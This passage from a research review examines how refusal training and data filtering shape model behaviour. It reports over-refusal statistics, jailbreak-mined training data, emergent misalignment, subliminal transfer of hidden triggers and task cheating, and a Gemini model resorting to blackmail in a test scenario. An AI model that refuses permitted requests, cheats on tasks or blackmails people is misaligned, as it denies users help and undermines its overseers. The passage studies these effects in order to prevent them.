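| Single-attempt refusals, general harmless prompts with the model's own answers | 76.0% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Single-attempt refusals, general harmless prompts, harmless halves of pairs | 74.8% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |
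| Refusals completed with stock answers, general harmless prompts | 79.5% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| Refusals completed with stock answers, general harmless prompts, harmless halves of pairs | 82.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

These results support the first part of the claim about keep filters, since the model learned to refuse new prompts of the kind it trained on, but they count against the second part, that behaviour on borderline cases stays the same. *XSTest* uses the same harmless prompts before and after training, and the rise of about 70 points is much larger than the 8-point maximum difference between two training runs.

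The evidence has two limits. Nobody reported how the filter would score the *XSTest* prompts, so although their wording is borderline, their scores may not be near the filter's threshold. And the training set in the second row contains only refusals.

Adding harmless prompts removed much of the spread but not all of it. In the third row, refusals on *XSTest* are almost back to the original level, but the model still refuses 31% of the harmless political requests, which a developer who checked only *XSTest* would have missed. López-Ávila and colleagues do not report the untrained model's result on those requests, but it refused only 9.5% of the harmful political prompts, so it probably would have refused few of the harmless ones.

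Most of the wider safety gain also disappeared once the training set included harmless prompts, and unsafe answers to other harmful requests rose back to around 20%. This is the expected result if a general tendency to refuse caused both effects.

The model refused fewer *XSTest* prompts when it had written the answers to the harmless training prompts itself. After four passes on single-attempt refusals, it refused 15.2% when trained with SafeChain's answers, which came from a larger model, and 5.2% when trained with its own answers, which WildGuard had checked. Using its own answers modestly raised the unsafe-answer rate.

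Refusal does not always spread this far. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on general harmful prompts and on harmless prompts paired with the model's own answers. Harmful answers on HarmBench, one of the three general collections, fell from 35% to 9%, while refusals on *XSTest* rose only from 0.4% to 1.2% (from one prompt to three).

### Whether restoring the dropped prompts mattered

López-Ávila and colleagues compared single-attempt and completed data at matching stages of training but did not conclude that one was better. The fourth and sixth rows of the table come closest to isolating the effect of restoring the dropped prompts. Both training sets contain general harmless prompts and the harmless halves of pairs, but the sixth also includes the dropped prompts, paired with stock refusals. The refusal rate on harmful political prompts is 8 points higher with the restored prompts, while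 the largest difference the researchers saw between two runs of the same recipe was about 4 points.

The restored set also has about 24% more refusals, so the gain may come from the amount of refusal data rather than the particular prompts. On the harmful halves of the test pairs, the two models hardly differ (87.4% and 87.8%). The model trained with the restored prompts refuses slightly more harmless requests, but the difference is no larger than the variation between runs.

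Training on retried refusals, which are written for the prompt itself, was not reliably better than training on stock ones. When both training sets included general harmless prompts, Qwen3-8B refused 84.2% of the harmful political prompts after training on retried refusals and 79.5% after training on stock ones, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B refused 54.4% with retried refusals and 79.2% with stock ones.

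None of these runs shows how the model responds to prompts like those the filter dropped. A direct test would set aside some of the 8,009 dropped prompts, train one model with the rest restored and another without them, and compare how often each model refuses the prompts set aside. The coverage gap in the dataset is well measured, but its effect on behaviour remains unknown without such a test.

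### Surface cues and refusal triggers

Models trained to refuse harmful prompts learn to refuse based on whatever features those prompts share, and many of those features are harmless. Röttger and colleagues wrote *XSTest* to expose the resulting refusals of safe prompts. It contains ten types of safe prompt, with 25 prompts of each type, including words with two meanings ("Where can I buy a can of coke?"), figures of speech, violent acts in games, historical events and questions about fictional people.

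In 2023, Röttger and colleagues tested the chat version of Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. It refused most often when the prompt involved violence in a safe context, such as a video game, fully refusing 24 of those 25 prompts. Without the system prompt, full refusals fell to 14% overall. Röttger and colleagues attribute the errors to lexical overfitting, in which the model reacts to particular words instead of the whole request. They suggest that a word like "killing" may have appeared mostly in unsafe prompts during training, but they could not check because Llama 2's training data are not public.

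In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation on data they controlled. They asked GPT-4o to remove the harmful intent from each harmful training prompt and keep the rest. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They call the harmless remainder a refusal trigger. GPT-4o also wrote three looser versions of each trigger, dropping more of its details each time.

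They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 from which someone had removed the safety training. The loss was

$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful}}+(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmless}}$$

so $\alpha=1$ means training on refusals alone, while $\alpha=0.2$ gives most of the weight to harmless requests with helpful answers. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless remainders.

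| Harmless request | Before training | Refusals only ($\alpha=1$) | Mostly harmless weight ($\alpha=0.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

This test matches the second part of the claim more closely than *XSTest* does, because each request is a small edit of a clearly harmful one and the researchers measured refusals before and after training. Training only on refusals changed the model's behaviour on nearly all of these requests. When harmless data had most of the weight in training, refusals still rose by more than 40 points on the loosest versions. Refusals were also less common on requests further from the training prompts, as the similarity factor $K$ in the training update would predict.

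Xue and colleagues found a similar pattern in a fine-tuned Llama 2 model. Its internal representations of the ordinary harmless requests it refused were closer to the triggers than its representations of those it answered.

The answers in the training set can strengthen the link between surface cues and refusal. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, split each training refusal into a stock statement ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and the reasons for refusing. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a pretrained model with no instruction training, on 1,024 ordinary requests and 256 harmful ones, varying only the form of the refusals.

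| Form of the training refusals | Safe *XSTest* prompts answered |
|---|---|
| Stock statement, then reasons | 39% |
| Stock statement only | 48% |
| Reasons, then stock statement | 60% |
| Reasons only | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% |

The model complied with at most 6% of the prompts in two sets of plainly harmful requests under all five conditions, so the better results on safe prompts came with little increase in harmful compliance. A stock statement fits any harmful prompt, so the model can learn when to produce it from a few suspicious words. To give a reason that names the act, the model has to represent what the user is asking for.

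A guard that accepts only recognisable refusals could therefore favour the kind of refusal that spreads most easily. López-Ávila and colleagues filled gaps with stock refusals of this kind, but the effect was inconsistent. After four passes with SafeChain's harmless examples, the model refused 25.2% of the *XSTest* prompts when the data included stock refusals and 15.2% with single-attempt data. When the model had answered the harmless examples itself, the figures were 4.4% and 5.2%.

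### Harmless examples close to the boundary

If shared cues cause over-refusal, the most useful harmless examples should contain those cues. Xue and colleagues compared 248 refusal triggers, each paired with a helpful answer, to about 22,000 general requests from the Alpaca collection. The results below are for the same version of Llama 3.

| | Before training | With Alpaca | With triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
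| Ordinary user requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School mathematics problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Harmless but suspicious requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The 248 matched examples prevented far more over-refusal than the 22,000 general ones, though the model also gave a few more harmful answers. When the researchers replaced the triggers with the looser versions, refusals on Koala rose from 21.1% to between 55% and 60%, so the triggers worked in large part because they resembled the harmful prompts.

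The paper states that its method reduces refusals below their level before training, but in these results refusals remain above that level on every test of harmless requests. The researchers counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify a mixed or unusually worded answer.

López-Ávila and colleagues apply the same idea to a boundary the developer chose. They wrote roughly 5,000 harmless counterparts to their harmful training prompts and trained the model to stay close to its original behaviour on the harmless ones. In one pair from the separate test set, the harmless request is about constitutional challenges in Pakistan, and the harmful one is for a compelling argument that the Pakistani army must be permanently disbanded.

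Adding the harmless counterparts to a single-attempt training set cut wrongful refusals on the test pairs from 32.94% to 4.16% after four passes. Correct refusals fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. The model therefore refused about 443 fewer harmless requests and answered 64 more harmful ones across the 1,539 pairs. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm those 64 answers could do.

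Adding harmless counterparts reduced wrongful refusals mainly on political requests. In the last two rows of the earlier table, wrongful refusals of political requests fell from 53.0% to 4.6%, while refusals on *XSTest* stayed at 13.2%. Similarly, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, wrongful refusals of political requests fell from 82.0% to 28.7%, while *XSTest* refusals went from 18.0% to 19.2%.

To reduce over-refusal outside politics, the researchers built another set of 11,955 harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding words. Training on it sharply lowered refusals on *XSTest*. But ten of the set's 18 prompt types are the ten types in *XSTest*, so the test probably overstates how well the model would handle other kinds of misleading wording.

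The researchers also used WildGuard to filter these harmless prompts. They removed 157 of the 12,175 candidates because WildGuard classified the prompts as harmful, and another 63 because the model had not complied. Few examples were lost, but unless the prompts really were harmful, these were cases where WildGuard or the model mistook a harmless prompt for a harmful one. A filter for harmless examples can therefore discard some of the cases that would best correct over-refusal.

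### Choosing prompts by the model's own failures

A developer can also build refusal data from the prompts a model handles badly. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) started with 5,000 jailbreaks, harmful requests disguised, for example as role-play, to get past a model's safety training. Llama 3 8B answered each prompt 64 times, and three guard models voted on whether each answer was harmful. The share of answers judged harmful was the prompt's difficulty score.

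The researchers kept the 2,388 prompts that produced both harmful and safe answers, and used one of the model's own safe answers as the training target for each. They dropped 2,607 prompts because the model never gave a harmful answer, and only five because it always did. With 64 attempts, the model produced at least one safe answer to almost every prompt, even without an instruction to refuse.

They trained one model on the hardest half of the 2,388 prompts and another on a random half. The hardest half still included prompts on which the model failed only about 10% of the time. In two further runs, they added an equal number of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks, with helpful answers. The control run used only ordinary harmless prompts.

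| Training data | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Jailbreak-like harmless prompts refused | Ordinary harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Control | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest half | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Random half | 3.1% | 78.6% | 35.7% |
| Hardest half, with jailbreak-like harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random half, with jailbreak-like harmless prompts | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

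The control run shows that fine-tuning by itself accounts for little of the over-refusal. Training on jailbreaks caused most of it, increasing refusals of ordinary requests as well as suspicious-looking ones. The harmless prompts reversed part of this increase, but refusals stayed well above their original level. Refusals also fell on jailbreak-like harmless prompts from a different collection (from 80.4% to 51.2% on the hardest half), so the improvement was not only due to the test prompts resembling the training data.

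Selecting the hardest prompts made little difference unless the training set also included harmless prompts. With harmless prompts included, selection lowered the jailbreak success rate from 7.9% to 5.1% but raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks from 30.0% to 49.0%. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B showed the same tradeoff. Jailbreaks succeeded 3.4% of the time with the hardest half of the prompts and 6.8% with a random half, while the wrongful refusal rates were 66.2% and 52.4%, respectively. Each condition appears to have had only one training run.

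Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model learns finer distinctions from the random half because that half includes easier prompts. Another possible explanation is that prompts on which the model often fails produce larger training updates, which push it further toward refusal, including on harmless prompts that look similar.

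## What the remaining examples teach after flagged ones are removed

The refusal experiments used keep filters. In some experiments, remove filters, which leave borderline cases in the training data, eliminated the unwanted trait, but in others the retrained model showed it almost as often as before.

### A mixture with a known source of harm

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tested removal on a dataset in which they knew which examples were bad. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations from UltraChat, a public collection. Training on the mixture caused emergent misalignment, but training on the harmless half alone did not. They scored all the examples, removed the 6,000 with the highest scores and retrained the model. They asked the retrained model eight general questions, 100 times each, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

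They compared four ways of scoring the examples:

- EK-FAC estimates each example's influence on the behaviour from gradients. It approximates $\nabla L(z)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(q)$, where $L$ is the loss, $z$ is a training example and $q$ is a question with an unwanted answer. This resembles the similarity factor $K$ in the training update, with $H^{-1}$ as a correction for the curvature of the loss.
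- The activation method measures how fine-tuning changed the model's internal activity on each example. The score is high if the change resembles the one on questions that bring out the behaviour.
- The probe is a logistic regression that learned to recognise answers showing the behaviour from a model's internal activity.
- The judge is another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which reads each example and rates it.

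| Method of choosing 6,000 examples to remove | Bad examples removed | Bad examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None removed | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random choice | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0 | 0% |

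The judge missed 163 bad examples, yet the retrained model gave no misaligned answers. Removing flagged examples can therefore work even when the filter misses some bad ones, at least when the trait comes from one recognisable source.

The number of bad examples a filter removes does not determine how much misalignment remains. EK-FAC removed 191 more bad examples than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. Dilution of the bad examples by harmless ones cannot explain this, because the activation method left fewer harmless examples in the training set. More likely, some bad examples have more effect than others, and the activation method removed more of those.

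Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, built four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and ranked the examples by their estimated effect on how "evil" a judge model would rate the trained model. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a model rated much more evil than one trained on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the model trained on the whole dataset scored about 1 out of 100, and the model trained on the selected examples scored roughly ten times as high.

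The ranking of methods is less certain. Kowal and colleagues found that gradient-based scores like EK-FAC's performed better than simple activity-based ones when the bad data were very different from the test questions, as with wrong solutions to mathematics problems. Rosser and Lee give a single figure for each method, and the gap of less than two points between EK-FAC and random removal could be due to chance.

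Removing flagged examples has also worked on data that nobody had deliberately contaminated. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, examined the preference training of OLMo 2 7B, which used pairs of accepted and rejected answers. During this training, the model began to comply with harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers used a probe to rank the 378,000 training pairs, removed the top 30,000 and retrained the model. Harmful answers fell by 63%. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused.

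### Broad habits that survived removal

Rosser and Lee then applied their scoring methods to ordinary fine-tuning data. They started with OLMo 3 7B as it was before instruction training and trained an adapter on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the data behind the published model. They chose seven behaviours that became stronger during this training:

- using bold text
- presenting both sides of a question
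- citing ethical frameworks
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers favourable to the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user.

For each behaviour, the researchers removed the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Except for refusal, targeted removal rarely did better than random removal. For example, only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" along with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", but removing 10% of the data, about fifty times as much, did not make the model use the phrase "your feelings are valid" any less.

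Removing the examples that the probe associated with ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but this doesn't show that the filtering worked. The retrained model also scored like the model before fine-tuning on all the other behaviours, because the training run had failed to turn it into a working assistant.

In a second experiment, Rosser and Lee selected training data without relying on scoring. They trained the adapter only on coding problems, which excluded ordinary conversations about politics or feelings. The liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides still came back. Bold text and validating feelings came back more weakly, and refusal did not increase. When they added the quarter of the full dataset most associated with refusal, the model began to refuse again.

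The refusal results are therefore what we would expect if models learn refusal from identifiable examples. This also fits the success in OLMo 2, where the unwanted behaviour was a failure to refuse. The other habits are evidence against the first part of the claim about remove filters, that a model will not learn the clear form of a trait once the clear examples are gone.

The comparison with the finance experiment is not quite fair to filtering, because there the researchers removed half of the dataset, including nearly all the bad examples in the best case. Removing 10% or 25% could leave many examples of a habit that is common in the answers. The judge was also told to look for signs of deference and uncritical acceptance, which have little to do with bold text. These objections do not apply to the coding experiment, where the researchers left out whole subjects regardless of their scores.

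### Seven explanations and a test on Gemini

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind published an informal study of the same problem in 2026. It lists seven possible reasons why a trait survives filtering:

1. The filter misses mild examples of the trait, and the model generalizes from them to stronger forms.
2. The answers carry hidden traces of the model that wrote them, an effect known as subliminal learning.
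3. The model learned a persona with the trait during pretraining, and some fine-tuning examples, such as those that state its name, lead it to adopt that persona.
4. The fine-tuning data as a whole suggest a certain kind of assistant, and the trait comes with it.
5. The fine-tuning prompts leave the right behaviour in the test situation undetermined, so the model falls back on what it learned in pretraining.
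6. Certain prompts make the model generalize strangely, even if their answers are good.
7. Pretraining fixed the trait so firmly that no fine-tuning data would remove it.

The team studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash. The model doubted that the year was 2026, resorted to blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and expressed negative emotion when a user kept telling it that it was wrong. OLMo 3 did not show these traits after its own fine-tuning.

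To find out where the traits came from, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from OLMo 3's fine-tuning data and collected four sets of answers. One was the original set, written by two other models, and the others came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

Blackmail and confusion about the date both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the answers came from OLMo's data. Kimi's and GLM's answers differed from Gemini's in a similar way. Since the prompts were the same, the answers must have made the difference. Changing the fine-tuning data removed these two traits, which rules out the last explanation for them. Negative emotion instead fell when the team switched to OLMo's prompts, whichever model had written the answers. Because the traits responded differently, they are unlikely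 to all come from a single Gemini persona.

The researchers then guessed that date confusion came from the 734 prompts for which Gemini's or OLMo's answer mentioned a date, and that blackmail came from the 540 for which either answer involved role-play. They tested each guess by changing the answers in that group alone or by dropping its prompts.

| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Trait after training |
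|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Present |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | Absent |
| None, prompts dropped | Gemini's | Present |
| None, prompts dropped | OLMo's | Absent |

For each trait, answers to a group of 5% to 7% of the prompts were enough to introduce or remove it, but dropping the same prompts changed almost nothing.

The evidence is stronger for date confusion than for blackmail. Replacing answers in other groups of prompts affected date confusion no more than the researchers expected from the number replaced. But almost every replacement affected blackmail, including one that covered only 89 prompts with refusals. The team suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays roles, but role-play prompts do not seem to be the only source. A model trained on OLMo's answers was also slightly less likely to notice the opportunity for blackmail, so a small part of the difference may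 reflect ability. It was still the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

### Why replacing an answer differs from deleting it

The training update from the earlier section on clear cases can explain this result. Treat the trait as a yes-or-no choice. Let $p$ be the model's current probability of showing the trait on a flagged prompt, and let $K$ be the similarity between that prompt and a test prompt. In one training step, the flagged prompt changes the test prompt's logit by

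$$\begin{aligned}
\text{answer with the trait:}&\quad +\eta K(1-p)\\
\text{prompt deleted:}&\quad 0\\
\text{answer without the trait:}&\quad -\eta K p
\end{aligned}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Deleting the example changes the update by $\eta K(1-p)$, while replacing the answer changes it by the full $\eta K$.

Suppose the rest of the data already makes the trait likely, with $p=0.9$. Deleting the example then removes a push of only $0.1\,\eta K$ toward the trait. Replacing its answer removes that push and adds one of $0.9\,\eta K$ away from the trait, so it has ten times the effect of deletion. If the rest of the data leaves the trait unlikely, with $p=0.1$, the example's push toward the trait is $0.9\,\eta K$, and deletion achieves most of what replacement would.

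The finance mixture is like the second case. The harmless conversations did not incline the model to give misaligned answers, so the bad examples caused nearly all of the misalignment, and deleting them was enough to prevent it. Gemini's answers are like the first case. After the researchers removed the prompts about dates, more than 9,000 answers from the same teacher remained, and these were apparently enough to cause date confusion.

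The formula also predicts that replacement works best on prompts similar to the test, where $K$ is large. This matches the finding that only the date prompts had an unusually large effect on date confusion. If the model learned to be one kind of assistant from all its data, answers from another model should help whichever prompts they were used on.

Flagged answers in preference data are easy to replace because each pair already contains an alternative. When researchers at Goodfire swapped the accepted and rejected answers in the pairs that their probe ranked highest, harmful compliance fell by 78%, compared with 63% for deleting top-ranked pairs. The swap slightly lowered the model's score on school mathematics problems. Deleting whole sources worked better still. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing all the data from the four worst, borderline examples as well as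 clear ones, reduced harmful compliance by 84% with no loss on mathematics.

An edit that changes only the visible sign of a trait may not count as a replacement. Rosser and Lee deleted every bold marker from their training data, but the retrained model used bold text in as many answers as before. The simple formula would predict at least some reduction. The bold text may have persisted because the edited answers kept the structure in which it usually appears, but the researchers did not test this.

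*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (Dixit, 2026) compared editing training data with starting over. The data were about 1,000 synthetic records of an AI agent using software tools, including some harmful steps, such as lowering the priority of another program's process. Dixit fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on several versions of the data and measured how often it leaked confidential information in a fictional scenario.

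| Training data | Leaked information |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Records with harmful steps | 24.9% |
| The same records, harmful steps deleted | 24.6% |
| New records of the same kind of task, harmless from the start | 15.5% |
| A public dataset of tool use | 7.3% |

Deleting the harmful steps made no measurable difference, while generating new records removed almost half of the increase. The result also depended on which model wrote the records. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the new records in the table. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote harmless records for the same tasks, the rate was 11.0%. Dixit concludes that the instruction to include harmful actions had affected the rest of each record. The experiment used one model and a single test prompt for each scenario, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. The fine-tuned models also showed no scheming in a separate set of tests.

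### Mild examples that the filter missed

When unwanted behavior survives filtering, the most obvious explanation is that borderline examples remain in the data. A filter that removes examples only above a high threshold can miss most of the unwanted ones, as in the Gaussian example, and subtly wrong advice misaligned GPT-4o at least as much as blatantly wrong advice did. The Google DeepMind team could not tell whether date confusion survived deletion because of such examples or because of a broader persona.

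If mild examples are to blame, a filter that recognises them should do better than an ordinary one. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a filter that uses predictions of how a dataset will change a model. For each type of failure, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a language model reads part of the dataset and rates how consistently and how broadly the examples encourage bad behaviour. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often that failure has followed other fine-tuning runs and how often the model to be fine-tuned already shows it.

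The researchers tested the forecaster on models and datasets it had not seen. Given one case where the failure emerged and one where it did not, the forecaster gave the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. To filter a dataset, a classifier reads each example along with the forecast and drops those that show the predicted behaviour. The forecaster then makes a new forecast, and the process repeats until no predicted risk is above the level for harmless data.

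Chen and colleagues tested forecast-based filtering on 1,000 UltraChat conversations that had already passed an OpenAI content filter. On multiple-choice questions, it led to the least added misalignment in all four models they trained, although it tied with an ordinary classifier in one. Results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. The advantage over the other methods grew after they added sycophantic answers to 10% of the data, which suggests that the filter works best when the data has a definite fault.

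The benefit was less clear in conversation. In an automated audit of GPT-4.1, concerning behaviour rose by 0.09 with forecast-based filtering, 0.12 with the ordinary classifier and 0.13 with no filtering. The error ranges for forecast-based filtering and no filtering overlapped. Mild examples probably contribute to misalignment, but these results do not show that removing them solves the problem.

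Two other experiments suggest that a trait can spread without the flagged examples. In the sample record that Dixit prints, the edit removed two borderline steps as well as the harmful one, so the filter caught more than flagrant cases. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) filtered the training text during training.

They used on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answers and a teacher model supplies the probability of each token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, training lowers

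$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_s}\Big[\sum_n \log\pi_s(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})-\log\pi_T(y_n\mid x,y_{<n})\Big]$$

where $\pi_s$ is the student and $\pi_T$ the teacher. The student becomes more likely to write what the teacher considers probable. The teacher here was misaligned, and the student started out aligned. One might suppose that the student occasionally writes a bad answer, the teacher rates it highly, and training makes such answers more common. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every answer before the student trained on it. The filter discarded 15% to 20% of the answers, and after three passes the students were as misaligned as those trained without it.

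This result shows that the student did not need bad answers to become misaligned. It is weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning, because training on text alone does not pass on the teacher's probabilities directly. Here, the filter inspected the text, but the probabilities still reached the student through every remaining token. In a related test, Askin and colleagues trained a version of Llama 3.1 8B to match a misaligned teacher's probabilities on the reference solutions to mathematics problems. The text contained nothing objectionable, yet misaligned answers averaged 21.8% afterwards, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

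Their experiments with ordinary fine-tuning are a closer match. A misaligned teacher wrote answers to general prompts, and a strict filter removed the bad ones. After training on the remaining answers, Llama 3.1 8B gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time. When the teacher wrote solutions to mathematics problems instead, the figure was 25.6%, despite more than six times as many examples. Requests for advice leave much more room than mathematics problems for slightly bad answers that a filter could miss, so missed examples may explain part of the difference between the two figures. They are a poor explanation for the rise from 6.7% to 25.6%.

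### Signals spread through the answers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, could explain such a rise. In their best-known example, a teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too, even though a filter had removed anything that referred to the trait. They also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights toward the teacher's.

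The Google DeepMind team counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning, because Gemini 3 Flash and its teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, started from different weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) weaken that argument in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They trained students on numbers from teachers that preferred a particular animal, using many combinations of small models and training settings. They counted a run as a clear transfer if the student gave the animal a higher probability than every comparable student whose teacher lacked that preference.

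| Teacher and student | Runs with a clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia models with the same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but transfer is much weaker without them. Other studies have found the effect hard to reproduce across models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction for three animals. It also reports that a trait does not transfer if adding the corresponding direction to the model's internal activity fails to produce that trait. This study and the one by Tang and colleagues can both be right, since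 Tang and colleagues searched many settings for any that worked. Even with a shared starting model, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports measurable transfer in fewer than a fifth of 25 runs, and the effect was dropped from that study.

The transmitted traits can be more serious than a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained on unrelated data acquired hidden triggers and a tendency to cheat on tasks, though always less strongly than the teacher. In the Gemini study, students blackmailed more often than the teachers whose answers they had trained on, so simple copying does not explain that result.

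When subliminal learning does occur, it is hard to prevent by removing flagged examples. Tang and colleagues counted how often a biased teacher began its sequences with each number, then replaced all the numbers in an unbiased model's answers with random draws at those frequencies. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the transfer in Pythia models, and between 5% and 36% in four OLMo models. No single sequence in such a dataset reveals the preference, because the signal is in how common each number is across the whole dataset.

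In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of teachers' number sequences responsible for subliminal learning. They scored individual tokens as well as whole examples, using EK-FAC and other methods. For one model's preference for dogs, training on only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens had as much effect as training on all tokens. Removing whole examples generally worked less well than removing tokens, and in OLMo 3 7B it had almost no effect for two of the three animals. The signal can be concentrated in a few tokens and still be hard to filter out, because those tokens are scattered across many otherwise ordinary examples.

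In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) taught Llama 3.1 8B traits such as cheerfulness and overconfidence by altering 5% of its training data. For broad traits, removing the associated tokens was less reliable than methods that kept the data intact. One of those methods adds a prompt during training that asks for the trait, so the model learns to show it only on request.

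Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, make use of the spread. They fine-tune copies of a base model on different datasets from the same teacher. The skills that each copy learns depend on its dataset, but if the teacher leaves the same trace everywhere, one part of the change in the weights will be nearly identical in every copy. They estimate its direction as

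$$\hat u \propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ measures how much the changes vary from copy to copy. Subtracting this direction suppressed the students' animal preferences with little effect on their tasks, and the method did not require the researchers to know the trait in advance. It depends on the trait being more consistent across datasets than any useful skill is.

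### Traits from pretraining and situations left open

Filtering the fine-tuning data cannot remove what a model learned earlier. Rosser and Lee believe this is the main reason for their OLMo 3 results. Before fine-tuning, the model often went off topic and gave a usable answer only 14.5% of the time, compared with 49% afterwards. Some of the apparent change in its behaviour could therefore be a change in how often it gave usable answers.

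To separate the two, the researchers started the original model's reasoning with the word "Okay", which makes it more likely to respond as an assistant. In another test, they counted only usable answers. For some behaviours, this closed the entire gap with the fine-tuned model. Gaps remained for bold text, refusal and the validation of feelings, the same three that coding data had restored weakly or not at all. This agreement suggests that the original model already had the other four habits and that almost any fine-tuning brings them out.

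The validation of feelings does not fit this account. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it, but removing the top-scoring examples still failed to prevent it. The model may have seen similar examples earlier, during midtraining, a stage between OLMo 3's main pretraining and fine-tuning. The midtraining data, which the filter did not cover, include an instruction dataset that OLMo 3's developers later reused for fine-tuning. When Rosser and Lee started from the model as it was before midtraining, removing 10% of the fine-tuning data reduced the validation of feelings somewhat.

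A model's existing habits matter most when the fine-tuning data do not cover the situation. Coding problems do not show a model how to discuss politics, so its political answers depend on pretraining and on whatever else the coding examples bring out. Gemini's negative emotion may be a similar case. It depended more on the choice of prompts than on who answered them, and OLMo showed much less of it than Gemini after training on the same data, which suggests that the difference comes from pretraining. The Google DeepMind team did not investigate whether Gemini's usual fine-tuning prompts fail to cover the behaviour or include frustrating conversations that encourage it.

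If particular conversations teach the model to express frustration, deleting them could help. But if the data don't establish how the model should respond to repeated criticism, deleting more examples would not fix this, and the developer would need to add conversations in which the model stays calm.
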